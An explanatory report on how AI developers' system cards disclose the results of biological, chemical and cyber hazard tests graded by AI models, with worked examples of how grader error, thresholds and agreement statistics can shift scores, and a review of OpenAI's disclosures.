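# How frontier AI system cards disclose hazard results graded by AI models, and what outside reviewers say

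## System cards, hazard tests and where a model does the grading

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report how it tested the model for safety and what it found. Similar documents are called model cards, model reports or safety cards. Part of a card covers ordinary failings, such as inventing facts or going along with requests for abusive content. Another part covers severe hazards, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or break into well-defended computer systems. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) call tests for these hazards dangerous capability evaluations in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting them; this report calls them hazard tests. Some hazard tests are graded by another AI model instead of by a human expert or against an answer key. Companies cite hazard results to support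 claims about how dangerous a new model is, so it matters how the grading works and how much of it a reader can check.

Companies have published system cards largely as a matter of their own policy. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which governs the Claude models, as a voluntary framework. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to publish, for major deployments, the scope of the testing, the capability evaluations in each hazard area and the reasoning behind the decision to release, with redactions where needed for safety or intellectual property. Law has begun to affect publication too, and OpenAI (2026) has explained how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

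AI companies have disclosed their biology tests unevenly. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, looked at eight companies in June 2025 and counted ten biology tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and four in OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini. They found no information published by then on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any.

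Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, but an updated model may get only a supplement. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, for example, is an addendum issued with a revised version of Claude Opus 4. Developers also amend cards after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 came out on May 28, and its changelog records a correction to a technical detail six days later.

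### From test results to a capability level

Hazard tests help developers decide which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* requires the developer to adopt stricter protections if a model passes a certain level of capability. OpenAI's framework works the same way, with two levels called High and Critical.

In biology and chemistry, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, towards creating a known threat. It rates a model Critical if the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole cycle of engineering a biological threat without human intervention. In cybersecurity, High means the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them from start to finish against reasonably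 hardened targets. Critical means the model could, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a high-level goal. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. These definitions come from version 2 of the framework, which OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

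Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes in company documents, shows that the May 2026 wording requires that the model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists in developing such a weapon from end to end. The earlier wording concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Substituting for a specialist sounds harder than helping one, though Anthropic called the change a clarification. Google DeepMind has comparable Critical Capability Levels, and Google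 DeepMind (2025) added a further tier, Tracked Capability Levels, in April 2026.

Under OpenAI's framework, every covered model goes through automated tests, which the company calls scalable evaluations. For each test, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score it will treat as a sign that the model may have reached the High or Critical level. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. The committee can conclude that the model has reached the level, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as red teaming by human experts or a laboratory study. It then makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

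The committee weighs all the evidence, including how robust the test methods were, so a test score alone does not settle the level. OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry at release, but stated in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that test results and expert assessments together meant it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. By September 1, it had gathered more evidence and designated the model Critical in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but described this judgement as much less clear than for earlier models. It later placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 and not CB-2, partly because it judged that Opus 5 posed no more risk in this area than Mythos 5. When a decision is this close, a few points on a test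 can matter, so the choice of grader can matter too.

### What does the scoring

A model grader, which some system cards call an autograder, is an AI model that scores another model's answers. Whether a hazard test can use one depends on how the test converts the model's output into a score.

| What produces the score | Typical hazard test | Room for a model grader |
|---|---|---|
| An answer key | Multiple-choice questions | None: software matches the chosen letter |
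| A reference answer or rubric | Short-answer tests; long-form tasks such as a full experimental plan | Yes, in place of a human marker |
| A program that checks for success | Cyber exercises with a hidden string (a "flag") to capture; exploits that must run | None for pass or fail; some for partial credit or for reviewing logs |
| A laboratory measurement | Predicting a property that scientists have measured | None: the prediction is compared with the data |
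| Expert judgement | Red teaming, where experts probe the model; uplift trials, which compare people who have a model's help with people who do not | Little in red teaming; some in trials, if a rubric scores the participants' work |

One card can include several of these kinds of test. The biology section of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, covers knowledge questions, long-form virology tasks, expert red teaming and uplift trials.

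Multiple-choice tests are the simplest to score, but they have drawbacks as a measure of danger. The options can contain accidental clues, and someone planning an attack would have no list of answers to choose from. McCaslin and colleagues also cite evidence that multiple-choice scores may correlate poorly with scores on open-ended questions. For these reasons, some evaluators prefer open-ended questions. When testing o3, OpenAI rewrote a public multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols as an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic. However, a person or a model has to judge open-ended answers. Some test designers have also found that multiple-choice questions with an unstated number of correct options can be harder than open-ended ones, because a language model can hide thin knowledge behind fluent writing in an open-ended answer.

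When a system card calls a test "automated", it can be unclear whether software checked the answers against a key or a model graded them. Ho and Berg estimated that automatically graded question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These shares measure how much testing ran without a human grader, but they do not separate multiple-choice tests scored by software from any written answers graded by a model. Only the model-graded tests raise questions about the grader's judgement.

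Assessments at the upper levels still rely heavily on human work. Anthropic used both human-run and automated evaluations to conclude that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* emphasizes that this conclusion depends on the human-intensive ones.

### One question, from answer to percentage

A harmless, invented example uses the polymerase chain reaction, a routine method of copying DNA. Each cycle begins by heating the DNA to about 95 °C to separate its two strands. Suppose a model is given a protocol with this step set to 75 °C, told that the reaction produced no copies, and asked for the error, the reason and the correction.

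The test's writers prepare a rubric, a written list of the points an answer must contain and what each is worth. The rubric here gives one mark for each of three points: the fault is in the strand-separating step; at 75 °C most of the strands stay together, so copying cannot start; and the step should run at about 95 °C.

The model under test then answers, "The heating step is too cool to pull the strands apart, so nothing gets copied. Run it at 90 °C or above." A hazard test would often use a special version of the model. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, since a refusal would earn no marks and make the model look less capable than it is.

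A second model, the grader, now receives a prompt containing the question, the answer, the rubric and instructions. McCaslin and colleagues print sample instructions that tell the grader to compare each step in the response with the closest step in a "gold standard" answer, accept paraphrases, and award one point or none. The grader finishes with a table of points, a one-sentence justification for each and a total. In the invented answer, the first two points are easy to grade, but the third depends on the grader's judgment. "90 °C or above" includes the right temperature but is vaguer than the rubric, so a strict grader would withhold the point and a lenient one would award it.

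A model grader can give the same answer different marks on different runs, so the sample procedure collects five scores for each question and takes the median. If five runs on this answer gave 2, 2, 3, 2 and 3, the recorded mark would be 2 out of 3. The median reduces random variation but does not correct a grader that is consistently too strict or too generous.

Suppose the test has 100 such questions, worth 300 marks in all, and the developer has set its threshold at 60%, a figure McCaslin and colleagues use in one of their illustrations. A score below the threshold counts as strong evidence that the capability is absent, and a score at or above it calls for more testing. A model that earns 174 marks averages 58%, which is below the threshold. But if a slightly more lenient grader had awarded ten more of the borderline marks, the same model would have scored 184, or 61.3%, and would need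 more testing.

### Why developers use model graders, and what readers see

The main reason to use a model as the grader is the time and money that human grading takes. McCaslin and colleagues regard grading by human experts as slow and expensive, though often the most credible method for complicated tasks. In one of their illustrations, three experts each spend eight minutes on every question, and in another, a test produces 1,920 answers. Combining these figures gives 768 hours of marking, or about nineteen working weeks, for one test of one model. The illustrations assume markers with doctorates in microbiology, and people without knowledge of the field may not be able to replace them.

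OpenAI argues in its framework that it now releases better models more often and therefore needs evaluations that keep pace, with deeper human studies at intervals to check them. A model grader can mark a new version within hours, or a dozen versions during training if the developer wants to watch a capability grow. Model grading also reduces the number of people who have to read the answers to hazard tests, which can contain dangerous detail.

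However, readers outside the company cannot tell from the final percentage alone how the answers were graded. The result depends on which model did the grading, its instructions, how strict the rubric was and how borderline answers were handled, so two developers could both report 58% after making quite different choices. The percentage also does not show whether the grader makes mistakes or favours answers from models of its own family, a bias that researchers have documented.

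Developers have good reason to withhold some details, because a rubric for a dangerous task comes close to being instructions for it. OpenAI could be more open in the GPT-5 card about tests of factual accuracy, giving the exact grading prompts for one and reporting for another that human checkers agreed with the grader 75% of the time. Yet Ho and Berg concluded that hazard is unlikely to be the full explanation for what cards leave out, because some of the missing details, such as the range of possible scores on a test, would not help an attacker. They added that companies have an incentive to under-report dangerous capabilities or test for them too lightly, and that outsiders can do little more than trust the published results. The grading model's name and its rate of agreement with experts also seem harmless to publish, since neither reveals any answers.

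## What a reader needs to know about a model grader

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, lists 28 criteria for what a developer should disclose about a chemical or biological test. Three apply only when a model does the grading. Another, on where the answer key or rubric came from, applies to every test but matters more with a model grader, because a model may simply apply an incorrect rubric where a human expert might notice the error.

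The three lead authors each drafted a version, starting from a checklist their co-author Luca Righetti had written for analysing developers' reports, and then merged the drafts. They got comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and changed or dropped criteria that reviewers flagged as too sensitive to publish. Five people also used a near-final version to score two recent model reports, to check whether different readers would give similar scores.

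Under STREAM, a reviewer gives a report half a point if it meets the stated minimum for a criterion and a full point if it also meets the rest of the requirements. Only information in the report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for a detail that appears elsewhere, such as in the paper that introduced the test. A developer can withhold a hazardous detail and still get credit if it shares the detail with an independent body that attests to it.

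The points measure only how well a developer reports a test. A developer could earn all of them by carefully describing a badly designed test, since the description would let outsiders see the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to recent model reports.

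| Criterion | Minimum (half a point) | Full credit (one point) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.iii: origin of the answer key or rubric | How the writers produced it, with their qualifications and affiliation; for an unmodified public test, its name and its designers' institution | Also any quality checks on the grading materials, and the treatment of ambiguous questions |
| 2.v-a: identity of the grader | The base model | Also whether the developer fine-tuned or otherwise modified it, and how |
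| 2.v-b: grading process | A short description of the rubric, the instructions and the way the grader judged answers | Also a sample prompt, with redactions if necessary, the number of scores per answer and the method of combining them |
| 2.v-c: grader validation | Whether the developer compared the grader with human experts, with another model grader or with nothing; for experts, their number and qualifications | Also an agreement statistic, and whether the comparison covered all the answers or a subset; or, where there was no validation, a brief explanation |

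Readers need to know about the rubric because it determines which answers count as correct. Mistakes in it distort the score, and ambiguous questions add noise. A capable model can look weak if the rubric rejects a correct quantity in unfamiliar units, and a model can gain marks by guessing if the rubric is too loose. In the sample text that McCaslin and colleagues offer as good practice, two microbiologists write the rubric, the research team refines it while reading graded answers, and two more experts check the result. The team then drops the five questions on which the checkers disagreed. This work is necessary even if the grader is validated, because an expert and a model using a rubric with the wrong temperature will make the same mistake and therefore agree closely.

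Readers need to know which model did the grading because some models grade better than others. A developer that uses one of its own earlier models as the grader also risks family bias. In a 2024 study that McCaslin and colleagues cite, graders recognised answers from related models and scored them higher.

Readers need the grading instructions because vague ones produce unreliable marks. They also need the number of samples because a grader's marks vary from run to run.

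Under STREAM's validation criterion, a developer that never checked its grader and briefly explains why earns the full point, while one that had experts re-mark a sample and described those experts, but left out the agreement statistic, earns half. This is odd but defensible for a reporting standard, because readers of the first developer's card at least learn that the check is missing. However, readers can't tell from a high STREAM total how many of a developer's graders were checked. The criterion also accepts a comparison with another model grader, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with experts if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

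### How grading errors can move a score

GPT-6 Astra scored 41.36% on a 108-question short-answer test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). That is about 12.6 points below the test's indicative threshold of 54%, which comes from human experts' scores. Whether that gap is wide enough to rule out that the model crossed the threshold depends on the grader's mistakes.

On a question marked pass or fail, a grader can go wrong by failing a correct answer or by passing a wrong one. Let s be the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and c the share of wrong answers that it rejects. (Medical statisticians call these sensitivity and specificity.) Let p be the true score, meaning the share of the model's answers that really are correct. The grader passes s·p of all the answers rightly and (1 − c)(1 − p) of them wrongly, so the observed score q is

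q = s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)

and solving for the true score gives

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts it to model graders, estimating s and c from answers that humans have also marked. The jobs site Indeed uses the same formula in *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* (2026) to correct counts produced by a language model.

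Suppose a hypothetical strict grader passes 70% of correct answers and rejects 97% of wrong ones. Then Astra's true score would be (0.4136 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.97 − 1), or about 57%, which is above the threshold. Conversely, a model with 62 right answers out of 108 (57%) would get about 43 of them past this grader, plus one or two of its 46 wrong ones, for about 45 passes, or 41%.

The table repeats the calculation for other error rates. All the rates are hypothetical, and OpenAI's grader may have a far lower error rate than most of them.

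| Assumed s | Assumed c | True score behind an observed 41.36% | True score behind an observed 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 41% | 54% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 37% | 52% |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 44% | 59% |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 50% | 66% |
| 0.70 | 0.97 | 57% | 76% |

If c stays at 0.97, the model's corrected score reaches 54% once s drops to about 0.74. A grader would have to miss roughly a quarter of the correct answers before its strictness could hide that the model had reached 54%. That is a high miss rate, but it could happen with a rubric that requires particular wording.

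The last column matters because the threshold is itself a test score. If the same grader marked the experts' answers with the same error rates, their 54% is also too low. With s at 0.70 and c at 0.97, it corrects to about 76%, so Astra's corrected score of 57% is still below the experts'. This holds for any error rates where s and c add up to more than 1, because the correction then keeps the scores in the same order. But if people marked the experts' answers accurately and a strict model marked Astra's, the threshold stays at 54% and Astra's corrected score is above it.

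A reader comparing a model with a human baseline needs to know who graded the human answers. STREAM covers this in its section on baselines, which gives full credit only if a report discloses any important difference between the model's test and the humans' test. Even the same grader can make different errors on human and model answers. For example, an expert who writes a correct fix in six words may lose marks that a model earns by writing out the whole explanation. In that case, the experts' true score is higher than their raw score, and the model is further behind than the raw figures suggest.

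Graders can also be too lenient. In an example from the presentation slides for *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the grader passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. It would give a score of 30% to a model that got everything wrong and 90% to a perfect model. It overstates true scores below 75% and understates those above. Understating is the worse error in a hazard test because it can make a dangerous model look safe. The hypothetical grader with s at 0.70 and c at 0.97 understates every true score above about 9%.

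### Agreement figures

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers for an agreement statistic rather than s and c, and suggest Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha or a Spearman correlation. The simplest measure of agreement is raw agreement, the share of answers that the grader and the experts mark the same way.

Raw agreement is useful on a pass-or-fail test because it limits how far grading errors can move the score. If a grader and the experts agree on 90% of a model's answers, their scores cannot differ by more than 10 percentage points. Astra's true result would then lie between 31% and 51%, which is below the threshold even if every grading error lowered its score. Agreement would have to be below about 87% for grading errors alone to hide that Astra had crossed the threshold.

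But this limit depends on how precisely agreement is measured. If experts re-mark 50 answers and match the grader on 45, agreement is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 79% to 96%. At the lower end, errors could account for 21 points, well over the 12.6 that separate Astra from the threshold. In STREAM's sample text, experts re-mark 192 of 1,920 answers. If 173 of those matched, again 90%, the interval would narrow to between 85% and 94%, which still leaves a small chance that Astra's true score is on the other side of the threshold. The number of re-marked answers therefore belongs next to the agreement figure.

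Raw agreement also flatters a grader when most answers deserve the same mark. Say a weak model answers 100 questions and the experts pass only 10 of its answers. A grader that fails everything agrees with them on 90. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement with what two graders would reach by chance, given how often each of them passes an answer:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

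Here the experts fail 90% of the answers and the grader fails all of them, so chance agreement is 0.90 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90), or zero. If the experts and the grader each passed 50 of 100 answers, with 5 grader errors in each direction, raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80.

Suppose a developer validates a grader that marks every answer wrong, using answers from a weak model that got 10 of 100 questions right. The developer could report 90% agreement, but a much stronger model that got 60 questions right would still score zero with that grader. An agreement figure therefore needs to come from answers like the ones in the reported test, ideally from the new model itself.

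Kappa treats the two graders symmetrically, so a reader who sees only the kappa cannot tell which way to adjust the score. If the strict grader from the hypothetical above had marked Astra's answers, it would have agreed with experts about 82% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.64. A lenient grader that turned a true score of 41% into 57% would have the same agreement rate and kappa.

A Spearman correlation, the statistic in STREAM's sample text, is worse in this respect because it measures only whether two graders rank the answers in the same order. A model grader that gave every answer on a 30-mark task 5 marks fewer than the experts did would still have a correlation of 1. For a long-form task with a threshold, a correlation of 0.8 is therefore little evidence of whether the marks are too low. Krippendorff's alpha does reflect a constant difference if the developer uses the version for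 numerical scores, and it can handle more than two graders.

For a pass-or-fail test, four counts would be more useful to a reader than any of these statistics: the number of answers that both the experts and the grader passed, that both failed, that only the experts passed, and that only the grader passed. A reader could use these counts to calculate s, c, raw agreement and kappa.

Prediction-powered inference is a second way to correct a score from those counts. It takes the grader's score on all the answers and adjusts it by the average gap between human and grader marks on a small sample. If experts passed 8 more answers than the grader did in a sample of 50, the gap is 16 points, and an observed 41% becomes 57%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares this method with the Rogan–Gladen formula. The two behave differently when the sample does not resemble the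 full test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* argues that the Rogan–Gladen estimate stays unbiased under such shifts, while other methods can become biased, but that it has a wider margin of error. The Rogan–Gladen estimate still relies on s and c being the same in the sample and in the test.

Neither correction makes up for a small sample. If the experts re-marked 50 answers and passed only 10, the estimate of s would depend on those 10 alone. If the grader had passed 7 of them, the estimate would be 0.70, with a 95% interval from about 0.40 to 0.89. With c at 0.97, an s of 0.89 would put Astra's true score at 45%, under the threshold. An s of 0.40 would put it above 100%, which is impossible and shows that 10 answers are too few for a reliable estimate.

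The slides show that, for a fixed budget of human marking, combining a sufficiently accurate grader with the correction gives a more precise score than human marks alone. The paper also proposes a way to allocate the human marks to narrow the margin of error further.

### What validation studies in biology have found

Two public studies from RAND, an American policy research organisation, provide evidence on how well model graders mark biology answers. The earlier one, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025), assessed 11 models from an older generation, of which GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3 did best. The researchers asked the models knowledge questions and had them write step-by-step instructions for common laboratory procedures, which a model grader marked against rubrics.

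The researchers reported that, in preliminary work, the grader performed as well as human experts. They also wrote that only a more rigorous study of its accuracy could settle how well it works, and they planned to make the rubrics clearer and improve how they handle the order of steps. Order is difficult to grade because a rubric that simply awards a point for each step gives full marks to a protocol that has every step in the wrong order. McCaslin and colleagues cite the study as a case where the first criteria were too rigid and the researchers had to loosen them as they went.

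The follow-up, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), tested five ways of setting up a model grader, using five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, on four sets of answers that people had already marked. Two of the sets were in biology, and one of those used the 48 questions from the earlier study, each with a list of 1 to 22 items that an answer should contain. Three biologists with doctorates had marked one answer to each question, and Dev and colleagues treated the average of their marks as correct.

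Dev and colleagues measured accuracy by normalised mean absolute error, the average distance between the grader's mark and the experts' mark as a share of the scale. On a question worth 10 points, an error of 12% means the grader was off by 1.2 points on average. The simplest method put the whole rubric in one prompt. Another, which they call list-of-items, asked about each rubric item separately and added up the points. The errors on the 48 biology answers were as follows.

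| Grader | Whole rubric in one prompt | One item at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |
| People without biology expertise | 18.7% | not tested |

With the same rubric and answers, the error ranged from 12.0% to 26.3% depending on which model did the grading. Changing the procedure affected the weakest grader in the table nearly as much. These results support STREAM's requirements that developers name the grader and describe how it worked. However, the sample is small, and the 95% interval for GPT-4.1 runs from 8.6% to 16.3%, so the figures do not establish that it is better than GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

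Instructions made an even bigger difference on one of the non-biology sets, 596 answers to requests for harmful content, which people had marked for whether the model complied. GPT-4.1's error was 9.8% with the original rubric and 43.6% after Dev and colleagues had a model rewrite the rubric to be more detailed and structured. A prompt that looks more thorough can make a grader much less accurate, and a reader of a system card can't detect this from the grader's name alone.

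In the second biology set, models carried out a series of steps in a supplier's ordering system and were scored from 0 to 6. On the 70 graded runs, GPT-4.1 had an error of only 3.8%. However, only one expert marked each run, so any mistake the expert made was treated as correct. Checking whether a model completed a step in an ordering system is also probably easier than judging whether a written explanation of an experiment is sound.

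Dev and colleagues concluded that model graders perform at least as well as non-experts at a tiny fraction of the cost. GPT-4.1 marked the 48 answers in 16 seconds for 16 cents, compared with four hours and $240 for a person. Their evidence on accuracy is weaker for biology than for the school essays in the same study. Only three research assistants marked the biology answers. The grader's advantage over them was about five points in the simplest analysis, but it shrank to 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant, once the researchers allowed for differences between individual markers. They calculated that the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of 8 points or more.

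Non-experts are also the wrong comparison for most hazard tests, because the realistic alternative to a model grader is someone with a doctorate. The 12% distance from the experts' average is more useful, though some of it may reflect disagreement among the experts. If all of it were error in one direction, it would shift a test score by 12 points, close to the gap between Astra's 41.36% and the threshold, whereas random errors would largely cancel out. Mean absolute error does not distinguish the two cases, so Dev and colleagues chart each grader's bias separately.

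The main reason to doubt that these results apply to system cards is that Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote all 48 answers. A 2026 frontier model's answers are longer, more fluent and more often right, and their mistakes are likely to be harder to spot. If the Mistral answers earned few marks, a grader could have looked accurate partly by being harsh, as in the kappa example. The grading models are also old now. Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because of their cost and because their output is harder to reproduce. Newer graders may well do better, but that is a guess without a published comparison.

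Dev and colleagues advise test designers to validate their graders against experts in the field before relying on them, which need not take long for a short test. At eight minutes per answer, the figure in one of STREAM's illustrations, three experts could each mark a complete set of 108 answers in a total of about 43 hours, a little more than one person's working week.

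## OpenAI's biology results

GPT-6 Astra scored 41.36% on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, one of three tests in OpenAI's recent biology results that require judging a written answer. The others are a set of long-form questions about biological threats and a short-answer test called TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI has used all three, together with multiple-choice tests, to decide whether a model has reached the High level of its Preparedness Framework. It runs separate tests for the Critical level, and in September 2026 it changed them so that each compares the model's predictions with laboratory measurements.

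### What the tests ask and where the answers come from

The long-form questions cover sensitive information about each of the five stages into which OpenAI divides the making of a biological threat. OpenAI designed the questions and detailed rubrics with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy chosen for its experience with dangerous agents in national-security work. The GPT-5 card of August 2025 gives results for a helpful-only version of the model, one trained without refusals. OpenAI concluded that this version seemed able to put together threat-related information at all five stages.

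ProtocolQA Open-Ended covers ordinary laboratory work. FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, wrote the original multiple-choice questions by introducing a serious error into a common published protocol for each one. Each question describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure, much like the invented question about copying DNA. OpenAI removed the answer options from 108 of these questions.

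OpenAI does not explain how it produced reference answers for the open version. The obvious choice is the correct option from each original multiple-choice question, but it may be a poor reference because it only had to be better than the other options. An open question can have several fixes that would work in a real laboratory, and a grader given only one of them might fail a scientist or a model that proposed another. This might help explain why the 19 scientists OpenAI recruited for comparison, all with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience, had a median score of only 42% on errors that OpenAI calls "egregious". The protocols may also have been outside their specialities.

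OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to avoid published material that a model could have memorised. It asked scientists with doctorates in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering to write out protocols they had used themselves. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps substantially. The scientists then wrote three questions about each protocol by introducing a realistic mistake, such as a badly homogenised sample, and describing what went wrong. After independent experts reviewed the set, it had 52 protocols and 156 questions. The answer key should be more reliable than ProtocolQA's, since the person who introduced each mistake knew what it was. But a failed experiment can have several plausible causes, so a grader still has to decide how to score a good diagnosis that differs from the answer key.

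Two other tests at the High level have answer keys. The first, which Gryphon Scientific also helped write, has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists learn in the laboratory or from colleagues and that rarely appears in print. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI lists under the same heading, is a separate test that asks for written answers. The second is a set of virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk. Each question has four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it selects all the true ones and no others.

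### How OpenAI sets the thresholds

All four thresholds come from human scores, but OpenAI has described some of those scores inconsistently. OpenAI called 54% on ProtocolQA the "consensus expert baseline" in the GPT-5 card and again in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026). Four months later, in the Astra card, it called 54% the 80th-percentile expert score.

An 80th-percentile score and a consensus score are different measures, although they could have the same value. The 80th-percentile score is one person's, roughly the fourth-best of the 19 scientists. OpenAI describes the consensus score in the tacit-knowledge test as based on the experts' most common response to each question, so it reflects the whole group. With written answers, someone would first have to decide which differently worded responses were the same. The virology baseline has a similar problem, because 22.1% is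 described as the median expert score in the two earlier cards and as the mean in the Astra card.

How OpenAI sets a threshold can decide whether a model reaches it. For virology, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI now uses the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile. For tacit knowledge, it uses the consensus score of 80%, although the GPT-5 card gives the 80th-percentile score for that test as 63%. Astra scored 63.33%, so it would have reached the threshold without any adjustment if OpenAI had used the 80th-percentile score for this test too.

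### What OpenAI discloses about the grader

The table shows what OpenAI discloses about grading in the biology sections of four cards, including the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a model built for life-science research.

| Card | Date | Test | Grader named? | Instructions shown? | Validation claimed? | Agreement figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Long-form questions | Yes, o1-preview | No | Yes, with one expert | No |
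| GPT-5 | August 2025 | ProtocolQA Open-Ended, TroubleshootingBench | No | No | No | No |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | ProtocolQA Open-Ended, TroubleshootingBench | No | No | No | No |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | June 2026 | ProtocolQA Open-Ended, TroubleshootingBench | No | No | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | ProtocolQA Open-Ended, TroubleshootingBench | No | No | No | No |

OpenAI gives information about a grader's accuracy only for the long-form questions. It used a version of o1-preview from before safety training as the autograder, "validating agreement with a trusted biosecurity expert". It then adjusted the rubric and the grader in response to the expert's comments.

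This shows that somebody checked the grader, which OpenAI does not claim for the two short-answer tests. But a reader cannot tell how many answers the expert marked, how often the expert and the grader agreed, or whether the expert saw the grader's marks first. If OpenAI tuned the rubric until the grader matched the expert on a set of answers, agreement on that same set would overstate how well the grader does on new ones. The expert would need to mark a fresh set after the tuning, and OpenAI does not say whether this happened.

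The grader, o1-preview, was also almost a year older than GPT-5. OpenAI released it in September 2024, so the expert may well have checked its grading on answers from weaker models. GPT-5's mistakes could be harder for it to notice. Both models also come from OpenAI, which adds the risk of family bias.

None of the three 2026 cards in the table includes the long-form questions, so OpenAI names no grader in their biology sections and does not claim to have validated one. It also does not state that a model grades the short answers, although this is very likely because its framework relies on automated tests that it can repeat for each new model. Astra's ProtocolQA score is consistent with three attempts at each question, or 324 answers, and OpenAI also runs these tests on several comparison models.

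OpenAI shares more about graders in other parts of the same cards. For a GPT-5.5 Instant test for harmful stereotypes, OpenAI names GPT-4o as the grader and says its ratings were consistent with human ratings. In the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card, OpenAI describes LifeSciBench, a benchmark of useful research tasks, as "externally expert-judged".

### The experts' answers and the length of the model's

OpenAI does not say who marked the human experts' answers on either short-answer test. For ProtocolQA, it gives the number of scientists, their degrees and their laboratory experience. For TroubleshootingBench, it says that the 12 experts had doctorates. The 54% and 36.4% thresholds could have come from human markers or from the grader that marks the models. Without knowing which, a reader cannot be sure that Astra performs worse than the experts on ProtocolQA.

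Answer length could also affect the comparison. OpenAI found that longer answers can earn more marks on HealthBench, a set of health questions marked with rubrics, because they have more chances to include a point on the rubric. It now deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points to shorter answers. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, gave answers about 45% shorter than its predecessor's. OpenAI reported that these answers covered fewer of the details in the rubrics, and the model's adjusted score fell by 3.8 points.

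OpenAI mentions no such correction for its biology tests. It ran the GPT-5 card's tests at the longest answer setting it had trained into the model and warned that changing this setting can change the results. Long answers make sense in a hazard test because a developer wants to know the most a model can provide. However, if the grader rewards coverage, part of a model's lead over experts who answer briefly could come from the length of its answers. This would most affect TroubleshootingBench, where Astra is ahead of the experts.

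The margins of error also leave out grading mistakes. For GPT-5, OpenAI calculated 95% intervals by resampling the model's attempts at each question. It acknowledged that this captures the randomness in the attempts but not all the variation between questions, so the intervals can be too narrow on small tests. A grader that rejects the same correct answer every time would not widen the interval. GPT-5's reasoning model scored highest on TroubleshootingBench, one percentage point ahead of o3. That is a difference of fewer than two questions out of 156, which is too small to be informative without knowing the grader's error rate.

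### When the grading could change a decision

So far, OpenAI's decisions at the High level have not depended much on these scores. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High even though it scored below the expert figure on both short-answer tests. It had also treated GPT-5 as High, although that model scored below 54% on ProtocolQA and below 80% on tacit knowledge. An overly strict grader would have made no difference in either case, because OpenAI applied the safeguards anyway.

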